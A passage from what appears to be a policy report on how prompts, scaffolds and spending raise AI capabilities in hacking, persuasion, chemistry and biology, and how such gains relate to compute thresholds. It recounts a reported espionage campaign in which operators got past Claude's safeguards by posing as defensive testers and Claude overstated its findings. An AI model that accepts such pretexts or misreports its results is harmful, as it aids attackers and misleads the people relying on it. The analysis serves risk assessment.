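The Cybench result also reverses the usual order, with the weaker model gaining more from the larger limit. GPT-5.5 scored higher than DeepSeek, at 94.1%, but most of its successes had cost less than $0.80, so raising the limit helped it little. Once a strong model has solved nearly everything in a test, only weaker models have room to improve. If the capability threshold lies within the range of such a test, a larger budget is therefore more likely to change the threshold compute.

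### What a run costs

A single attempt costs little. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI reports that Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few close to $100. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for runs on The Last Ones. Testing becomes expensive because testers repeat runs across many tasks, whereas an attacker with one target needs far fewer runs.

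Failed attempts cost money too, so Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in 20 works, a success costs $200. With a small token budget, the cost per success is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly into runs that have already gone wrong. Testers can avoid waste by using the budget with the lowest cost per success, but they should also try larger budgets if they want to know whether a model can do something at all. An attacker after a valuable target may pay well above the minimum.

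DeepSeek's cost per success on Cybench rose with the spending limit. With a limit of $0.80, each success cost about 34 cents, including the cost of failed attempts. Raising the limit to $2.10 produced 12 more successes in 117 attempts, at about $1.50 each. (Kassianik and colleagues publish costs per solved challenge that are three times as high, because they divide the cost of three rounds of tests by the average number of challenges solved in one round.) The additional successes were still cheap, and they raised the score of a model that anyone can download from about level with Claude Opus 4.8's 76.2% at the $2.10 limit to ten points above it.

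AISI expects falling token prices to put large budgets within reach of more people, though price is still a real barrier on the most demanding tasks. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. As prices fall, an attacker with little money will be able to use the same weights for attempts that only a well-funded group can afford now. A test at today's typical budget would not have measured what the model does with a larger one.

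## Gains in chemistry, biology, persuasion and AI research

Most of the gains measured so far come from hacking and software tasks, where a model can often run a program and see whether its answer works. A model that plans a chemical synthesis or tries to change someone's mind usually gets no such feedback. The evidence from these other fields is uneven. Persuasion has been tested in very large experiments, chemistry has one well-known study of a 2023 model, and the biology results come mostly from models that researchers retrained.

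### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the participants' average final rating and that of a control group. It averaged 9.4 percentage points across conditions.

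The experiments measured training compute, prompts and further training on the same scale, which makes them unusually useful for setting a compute limit.

| Change | Added effect, in points (95% interval) | Persuading model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | Different models |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical post-training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | Different models |
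| Ten times the training compute, commercial models | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | Different models |
| Prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | Unchanged |
| Second-best prompt, instead of a basic prompt | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | Unchanged |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.45 (1.84 to 3.05) | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations, open models | 0.39 (−0.20 to 0.98) | Changed |
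| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of that of August 2024 | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) | Changed |

According to the fitted line, the best prompt increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training compute would. It told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Two prompts based on psychological theories of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One told the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing. A tester who had picked one of these because it looked more sophisticated would have underestimated how persuasive the models could be.

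The information prompt helped the stronger persuaders, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, significantly more than it helped the older GPT-4o. With the prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A gain that goes mainly to the most persuasive models does little to lower the threshold compute.

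It's doubtful that a threshold compute for persuasion exists among commercial models. The newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used about 12 times as much training compute. A compute limit between the two would have restricted only the less persuasive model. Scale affected persuasiveness more reliably among the open models, which the researchers had all tuned for conversation in the same way.

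#### The small model and its judge

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, produced what seems to be the most worrying result for a compute limit. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it moved opinion by 5.9 points (5.1 to 6.8) without any enhancement. In the same experiment, the older GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times the training compute, moved opinion by 8.5 points (7.2 to 9.7). When a second model chose Llama's replies, its effect rose to about 9 points, about the same as GPT-4o's. This gain seems to be the source of the headline claim that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

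The gain came from using a second model to choose Llama's replies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, Llama generated 12 possible replies, GPT-4o scored them, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score. The researchers separately trained Llama to persuade by fine-tuning it on successful conversations, but found no significant effect.

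Llama's weights did not change, so this counts as elicitation in the strict sense. But the complete system included a retrained GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained with Llama's $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP can match GPT-4o unaided. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. That is plausible as long as they can rent a large model as a judge. If a compute limit kept such models off the market, they would need a small judge, and the experiments used only GPT-4o as the judge.

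How much a judge helps depends on how varied the replies are and how well the judge can rank them. If the scores and the true effects roughly follow normal distributions, picking the best of $k$ replies adds about

$$\text{gain} \approx \rho\,\sigma\,m_k.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the replies' true persuasiveness, $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true persuasiveness, and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 replies to 20 adds only about 15% to the gain, whereas doubling $\rho$ doubles it.

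This fits the results for the commercial models, where the same method added only 0.63 points to the effect on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. The quality of post-training, rather than model size, seems to explain the difference, because the larger gain for open models is an average over Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, and the 405B model took about as much training compute as GPT-4o.

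#### Short replies hide part of the effect

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the information prompt with newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared them with human persuaders. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1). The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

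The researchers then limited the models to the debaters' length and speed. The models' replies had averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, but under the limits they were about 51 words long and took around 92 seconds. Their effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), nearly a third of the total, and they only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. The length limit is similar to a small token budget for an agent. A test that allowed only short replies would have missed much of what these models can do, though the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

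In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But all these figures come from paid participants who had agreed to have a conversation. It is less clear whether people would sit through a long, fact-filled argument with a chatbot in ordinary life, so a gain of a few points in the survey could be much less useful to a real campaign.

### ChemCrow and its two kinds of grader

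ChemCrow, from 2023, is an early case of a large gain from specialised tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) built it by connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools, including literature search, software for planning syntheses and a robotic laboratory run by IBM. They compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone, which had the same weights, on 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning.

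Four expert chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow's answers to GPT-4's, especially on harder tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives the average human scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. But when Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers, it scored plain GPT-4 higher. It gave high grades to answers that were fluent and looked complete, and missed their factual errors. They wrote in their 2023 preprint that this grader could not distinguish clearly wrong GPT-4 answers from ChemCrow's.

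Anyone relying on the automatic grader would have concluded that the tools made GPT-4 worse. This kind of error is unlikely in a hacking exercise, where the model either finds the flag or does not. In chemistry, a gain can go unnoticed because the grader knows too little about the subject. Expert graders are expensive, so testers can't easily compare dozens of scaffolds.

The gap between the human graders' two scores probably exaggerates how much tools help in general. The team worked with chemists to design tasks that test the use of chemistry tools, and plain GPT-4 had no internet access. GPT-4 did better than ChemCrow on some easy tasks that it could answer from memory. The graders rated the two systems' reasoning about equal, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both, so the tools mostly supplied facts and calculations that GPT-4 lacked.

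As with the Incalmo toolkit, a smaller model might therefore do nearly as well with the same tools. Bran and colleagues used only GPT-4, so they didn't test this. They point out that a chemist with access to the same tools could probably have got the same results by using them one at a time. ChemCrow therefore mostly saves experts work. It would increase ability more for someone who could not have used the tools without it.

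Newer models also start from a higher level. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* tested leading models on more than 2,700 chemistry questions. On average, the best models outscored the best human chemists in the study, though they still failed some basic tasks. Such a model would have fewer gaps in knowledge for ChemCrow's tools to fill, so the gain of 4.45 points on a ten-point scale is a poor guide to what the same tools would add now.

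### Biology results from retrained models

The evidence on biology is even thinner. The plateau on HealthBench comes from a test of clinical reasoning, which is quite different from laboratory work. Two other studies test tasks closer to those that worry regulators, but both retrained the model, so neither measures an elicitation gain in the strict sense.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, trained agents based on Llama-3.1-8B for two tests related to laboratory research. SeqQA covers DNA and protein sequences, and LitQA2 has questions whose answers are in the scientific literature. *Aviary* (2024) reports that the small agents matched or exceeded both human experts and the leading models of the time, at much lower cost. The agents learned partly by copying successful runs and partly through expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own successes. They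 also generated several answers to each question at run time.

Training Llama-3.1-8B took about a thirteenth of the $10^{25}$ FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Fine-tuning adds to that compute, but a small model would need a great deal of it to reach the threshold. A limit on training compute set at that level would therefore not have covered these agents.

The comparison with leading models is not entirely clear, because *Aviary* describes its agents more generally as beating frontier models that answered zero-shot, that is, directly and outside the agent environment. The tools probably account for part of the small agents' lead, and a leading model with the same tools and training might well have regained it. SeqQA and LitQA2 are also narrow tests, and a small model trained to do well on them is not necessarily good at planning an experiment.

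Copying successful examples helped these agents but added almost nothing in the persuasion experiments. This may be because a sequence question has a known answer, so a successful run almost certainly contains useful steps, whereas a listener may change their mind for reasons unrelated to anything the model did well. A model that imitates such a conversation also learns its irrelevant features.

#### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

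Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make the models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges.

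The retrained models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offers only through its own servers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the retrained gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cyber, even though OpenAI retrained it with what the card calls a field-leading training stack. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b.

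This is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed test, because the testers had more money and skill than most attackers and could change the weights. If a leading laboratory cannot raise a model above a threshold with months of work, a hobbyist with a better prompt probably can't either. However, the result shows only the model's final capability, not how much it improved. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it was deciding whether to release its own product, and later attackers will have newer methods than those available in 2025.

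### Software repair and machine-learning contests

Evaluators who worry about AI systems doing AI research often start by testing how well models do software work. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs in Python projects, and SWE-bench Lite is an easier subset. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. The lowest score came from an early system that retrieved relevant files and had the model write a fix, and the highest came from CodeR, which divides the work among several agents.

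The spread of 25.6 points is between the worst and best scaffolds on the public leaderboard, so it is a poor guide to how much a competent tester would have missed. The ratio is tenfold mostly because the starting score was very low, as with Naptime. OpenAI still took the spread as a reason to consider outside improvements when assessing a model's risk, and to keep testing models after training.

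Repairing the test changed scores almost as much as a better scaffold did. OpenAI paid software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the scoring could reject correct fixes. On the 500 tasks in the new version, SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33.2% with the best public scaffold, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase. A regulator who didn't know the test had changed could mistake the increase for a 17-point gain from better elicitation.

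SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". In an analysis of the skills it tests, Epoch AI found that most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, that models have likely seen some of them in training, and that scores depend as much on the scaffold as on the model's ability.

Elaborate scaffolds are no longer necessary for a high score. The SWE-bench team announced in July 2025 that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, had reached 65%, nearly twice GPT-4o's score a year earlier with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard now has a section where every model uses this minimal agent, so that differences in score reflect the models.

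#### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests work closer to AI research. It uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given problem. Agents have to prepare data, train models and run experiments, and the benchmark compares their results with those of the human entrants. The best combination of model and scaffold, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests.

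AIDE was built for this kind of contest. It searches through a tree of possible solutions, scores them and develops the promising ones further. According to *ML-Dev-Bench* (2025), it does better on MLE-bench than general-purpose agents such as OpenHands with the same models, o1 and GPT-4o. AIDE is less convenient for other machine-learning work, because its final output is always a piece of code and a score. When the *ML-Dev-Bench* team used it for such work, they had to retrieve the rest of its results from its working files.

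MLE-bench is still in use, and researchers have added larger collections of similar tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) finds that the same base model can still perform very differently with different scaffolds. The paper gives this as a reason to train the skill into the model, which is what its own method does. If that works, the gain will be part of a new set of weights and will no longer depend on who has the right scaffold.

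### Does it matter whether an agent can check its work?

AISI suggested that larger token budgets help most where an agent can check its own work. If the same is true of better prompts, tools and scaffolds, that would explain why the gains look largest in hacking and software. The cases in this section only partly fit that explanation.

| Case | Model | Before | After | Weights changed? | Could the system check its work? |
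|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, weakest and strongest scaffold | GPT-4 | 2.7% | 28.3% | No | Yes, by running code |
| MLE-bench, OpenHands and AIDE | o1 and GPT-4o | Lower | Higher | No | Yes, by scoring each solution |
| ChemCrow, human graders | GPT-4 | 4.79 of 10 | 9.24 of 10 | No | Only in part |
| Persuasion, information prompt | All models tested | 8.3 points | 10.6 points | No | No |
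| Persuasion, judge picks replies | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 points | About 9 points | Only the judge's | Roughly, through predictions |
| *Aviary* agents | Llama-3.1-8B | Small general model | Level with leading models or better | Yes | Yes, during training |
| gpt-oss, worst-case fine-tuning | gpt-oss-120b | Below "High" | Below "High" | Yes | Yes in hacking, less in biology |

The software results fit this pattern best, and AIDE's method depends on scoring its own attempts. The information prompt is the clearest exception, because one instruction raised the models' average persuasive effect by 27% even though they could not measure what their listeners thought. ChemCrow is a partial exception. It could use feedback from the robotic laboratory's software to correct a synthesis procedure, but most of its tools supplied knowledge rather than ways to check its work.

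An agent can also gain little despite good feedback. METR's technical tasks give agents plenty of feedback, yet Claude Code did no better on them than a simple loop. Capture-the-flag exercises are among the easiest tasks to check, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss on them directly, but the model still performed worse than o3.

The formula for choosing among replies suggests a narrower claim, that repeated attempts and searches improve results when the attempts vary and something can reliably pick out the good ones. Checking whether a program crashes as intended is a nearly perfect way to judge an attempt, while GPT-4 was useless at judging chemistry and the retrained GPT-4o fell between the two at judging persuasion. Prompts and tools that give a model missing facts or point it towards a better strategy can work without a judge.

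Which gain is largest also depends on the unit. The persuasion gain is 2.3 points on the attitude scale, compared with 25.6 points on SWE-bench Lite, but ten times the training compute adds only about 1.6 points to persuasion. Measured by the extra training compute needed to match it, the persuasion gain may be the larger of the two.

Researchers can also find gains more easily where results are easy to check. Anyone can run twenty scaffolds on a set of software bugs overnight and keep the best, but testing twenty prompts for persuasion takes thousands of paid participants, and testing twenty chemistry agents takes a panel of chemists. Few large gains are on record in chemistry and biology, and this may be because few people have been able to look for them.

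## What released models did once others built on them

Tests can show that a better scaffold raises a model's score, but not whether anyone will build that scaffold or what it will achieve on software that nobody prepared for a test. Field cases provide some of this evidence because they involve real programs and networks, and operators with their own budgets and reasons for wanting the model to work. But these operators rarely also run the model without the scaffold, and they seldom count their failures. A success therefore shows that a model had a capability by a certain date, but not how much the scaffold added.

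### Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite

Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent that succeeded Naptime and ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown flaw of this kind in widely used software.

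The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain, a task the team thought suited language models better than an open-ended search. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change that led the agent to it. The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and failed after 150 hours of processor time. But the team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The team does not say how many changes the agent reviewed without finding anything.

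Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.99 on Meta's small programs in June 2024, less than four months before the success on real software. That success could have come anywhere from a week or two to about half a year after the model's release, because Google opened 1.5 Pro to developers in spring 2024 but released an updated version under the same name that September, and Google Project Zero does not specify which one it used. The team worked at the company that made the model and had most of the scaffold ready, so outsiders might have needed longer.

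### The AI Cyber Challenge

Project Zero chose SQLite because of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. The organisers planted most of the flaws, but at the semifinal in August 2024 the systems also found a real one in SQLite, as DARPA (2024) reported. Project Zero then looked there for something more serious.

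Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, their systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. (DARPA elsewhere gives success rates of 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63 rather than 70. That is the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.)

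The seven systems spent $359,000 in the final, about $152 for each successful result, such as a confirmed flaw or a patch. Only $82,000 of this paid for language models, and the rest went on ordinary computing. The models answered 1.9 million queries, more than 100,000 of them from the second-placed system, built by Trail of Bits (2025). The systems combined language models with conventional software, and the totals don't show what that software would have found without the models.

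The $152 figure also excludes a year of development. AI companies gave the teams model credits worth far more than $82,000. Axios reports more than $1 million from each of four companies, while The Record (2025) reports $350,000 each from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Later users can avoid much of that expense because DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems.

Between the semifinal and the final, the share of planted flaws that teams found rose from 37% to 77%, or 86% by DARPA's other count. The teams had newer models by then and the tasks had changed, so the rise doesn't measure elicitation. The organisers set the year-long gap between rounds, so it doesn't measure how long discovery takes either. The finalists' later work is more informative. DARPA offered them another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports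 that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. Some of these might have been found earlier if someone had paid for the search.

### An espionage campaign built on Claude

Attackers have also built scaffolds around released models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

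The operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided the work among several copies of the agent and connected them mostly to open-source security tools. To get past the model's safeguards, they told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

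Claude overstated its findings, reported login details that did not work and presented public information as secret. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such mistakes would lower a model's score on a test that accepts only verified answers, but a human team can work around them.

The 80% to 90% figure is uncertain because Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do but had a poorer view of any work done elsewhere. The account also gives no comparison with the same group using Claude Code as sold. It does show that someone outside Anthropic built a working scaffold at most about seven months after Claude Code became available in February 2025. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the group used, so the time from that model's release can't be calculated.

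### Smaller models on the bugs that Mythos found

The most direct tests of whether older models already had a newly reported capability followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic described some of the software flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Security firms soon gave the same code to models that were already public. If those models could also find the flaws, the capability was older than Mythos and might need much less training compute.

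AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, was the first to publish, with Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave eight models the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with some background on how outside data reached it. All eight found the flaw without tools. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has 20 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion for each token. DeepSeek R1, the largest whose size he lists, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion.

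The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, explained it fully, and Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, labeled the OpenBSD code safe. On a third test, a harmless snippet that looks dangerous, gpt-oss-20b got the right answer and gpt-oss-120b did not. Fort concludes that ability in security does not rise smoothly with model size. That would be a problem for a compute limit, but there were so few tasks that some of the changes in rank could be due to chance.

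Fort founded AISLE, and his main conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model, favours his own product. The first objection to his study is that he did the hardest part for the models by selecting the code. Anthropic had needed about a thousand runs, costing under $20,000, to search OpenBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post by a former penetration tester, adds that Fort's OpenBSD prompt included the mechanism the models should think about. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided scan, but replied that a good scaffold would select the code itself.

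Three further tests are relevant to that reply. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each section with access to the rest of the code. Fort's *System Over Model* used a simple scanner in which a model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times.

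| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with context | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | Whole file, plain prompt | 2 of 40 runs, in part | 1 of 40 runs, in part |
| Fort, scanner | Whole file, in stages | 13 of 18 runs | None reported |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, divided by the model | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |

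Both outside tests included Claude Opus 4.6. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs with Semgrep's plain prompt but found it in all three runs with Vidoc's agent scaffold. The weights were the same, so this looks like a large elicitation gain, from a scaffold that did little more than make the model read the file piece by piece. GPT-5.4 missed the flaw in all three of its runs with the same scaffold, so the gain may be specific to this combination of model and scaffold.

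The comparison isn't controlled. Each firm marked its own results, and Semgrep required a fuller explanation than Fort did. When Semgrep supplied only the vulnerable FreeBSD function, no run earned full marks, although it reported that the three leading models all identified the nature of the bug. Semgrep and Vidoc Security also sell security products. Everyone who wrote prompts for these tests already knew what kind of flaw was in the file.

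### False alarms and working exploits

The whole-file tests did not require a model to find the right file in an operating system. Fort addressed this by having a model scan everything. He ran gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest current model at the time, over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code. His reviewers checked the 30 to 40 most promising of several hundred findings, and some were real, previously unreported bugs. Fort does not say what fraction of the findings were real. All the experiments in that study cost less than $100 in model fees.

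False alarms were a known weakness. After a reader's challenge, Fort had given six of the models in his first test the corrected FreeBSD function, and 12 of 18 answers still called it vulnerable. With the scanner's repeated reviews, only one of 18 runs made that mistake. An independent researcher got worse results on a larger sample. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner with Google's Gemma 4 31B on about 50 files. It reported 30 vulnerabilities, of which one was a real defect, and missed the FreeBSD flaw. The miss was bad luck, since 17 further runs on the relevant file all found it. An extra stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 findings to five, which still needed checking by hand. (The researcher sells a course on building such systems.)

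Mythos Preview produces far fewer false alarms. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of its about 23,000 candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 90.8%. The reviewed candidates may not be typical, but that rate is far higher than one in 30. A list with one real flaw in 30 may be good enough for an attacker if checking takes little effort, but maintainers who receive such lists from many people have a harder time.

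Mythos has its clearest lead in turning a flaw into a working attack. Fort asked his models only to describe how an exploit might work. At Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could build working exploits for flaws that vendors had already patched (*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). From 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. On 21 Windows patches, Mythos took full control of the system in eight cases. No other model did so, though Opus 4.8 could trigger 15 of the flaws.

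Xiao and colleagues nevertheless write that with enough time and a good enough harness, such exploits have "likely been possible for a while". Their experiment doesn't test that, because each attempt was limited to three million tokens and the Windows harness was deliberately minimal. AISI found models still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, so the older models' scores are lower bounds on what they can do. Anthropic also has a commercial interest of its own in Mythos looking exceptional.

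### How long the capability went unused

The delay depends on which of these abilities is measured. DeepSeek R1, first released in January 2025, 15 months before the Mythos announcement, could recognise the FreeBSD flaw in an isolated function. With Fort's scanner, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models released in August 2025 found the flaw in the whole file in two of three runs, and the larger found it in all three, so the delay for that task is eight months. The earliest model to find the OpenBSD flaw reliably in a whole file was Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, two months before the announcement. No earlier model gained full control of Windows in these tests.

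A re-test with hindsight can't show that anyone would have found the flaws at the time. AISLE's earlier work is better evidence, because nobody could have told the models where to look and Mythos was not yet available. The firm says that in the second half of 2025 its system found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a heavily audited encryption library, including all 12 that OpenSSL fixed in one security release. But AISLE used a range of models in a system built by its own experts, so the results don't show when any one model became capable of finding such flaws. The simple scanner with small models reliably detected only a handful of the same flaws.

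More spending on the search for software flaws may also explain part of what looks like a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits but finds its lead in discovering flaws unclear. In May 2026, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Running the 2025 models on the same projects with the same budget would show how many of those flaws they could have found.

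## Converting a gain into training compute

Researchers report elicitation gains in percentage points, hours or months, while a compute threshold is a number of operations. To adjust the threshold, a regulator needs to estimate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to improve the model as much as the better prompt or scaffold did. The evidence so far supports only rough estimates of CEG, and dividing the threshold by even an accurate CEG can give a misleading result.

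### Four steps and a survey

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the CEG in four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model with training compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model with the same training compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
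4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

In one example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model picked the best. This system beat a version with 175 billion parameters that answered without such help. The larger model had used 26 times as much training compute, so the CEG was more than 26.

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results for fourteen techniques and ran no experiments of their own. They found that most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some above 20. Adapting the model usually took less than 1% of its original training compute, though some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run it.

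| Technique | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Run-time cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | Above 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Above 10 on short programming tasks | None | About 80 |
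| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | 1 to above 20, depending on the task | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy picks from 100 solutions | Above 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier benchmarks, above 67 on harder ones | About 10% | 1 |

Only the two prompting techniques and LATS leave all weights unchanged, so the other techniques in the table go beyond elicitation in the strict sense. Epoch AI's summary of the survey, published under the same title, gives a single typical range of 5 to 30 for both groups.

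Heim and Koessler cite the survey for their view that enhancements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Yet Davidson and colleagues write in the survey that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pre-training. Both claims can be true if the largest gains are narrow. A CEG of 20 on a maths benchmark doesn't make a model as capable overall as one with 20 times the training compute. But a capability threshold is a score on one kind of task, so a narrow gain may be enough to reach it.

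### Why many of the values are lower bounds

Developers train models in only a few sizes, so an unaided model's score rarely matches an enhanced model's exactly. Davidson and colleagues instead looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger unaided one. The tool-using model in the table took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train and beat GPT-3, which took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, on several tests. Its CEG on those tests is therefore above 20, but the comparison included no larger unaided model, so it doesn't give an upper limit.

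These lower bounds apply only to the models and benchmarks behind them. Researchers tend to publish the comparisons that flatter their technique, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest value they found for each benchmark. Some of the larger models were also poorly trained for their size, which made extra training compute look less useful than it was. This affected the figure of 9 for step-by-step reasoning, which came from Google's PaLM models. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that were probably better trained, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven datasets. (On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation made no sense.)

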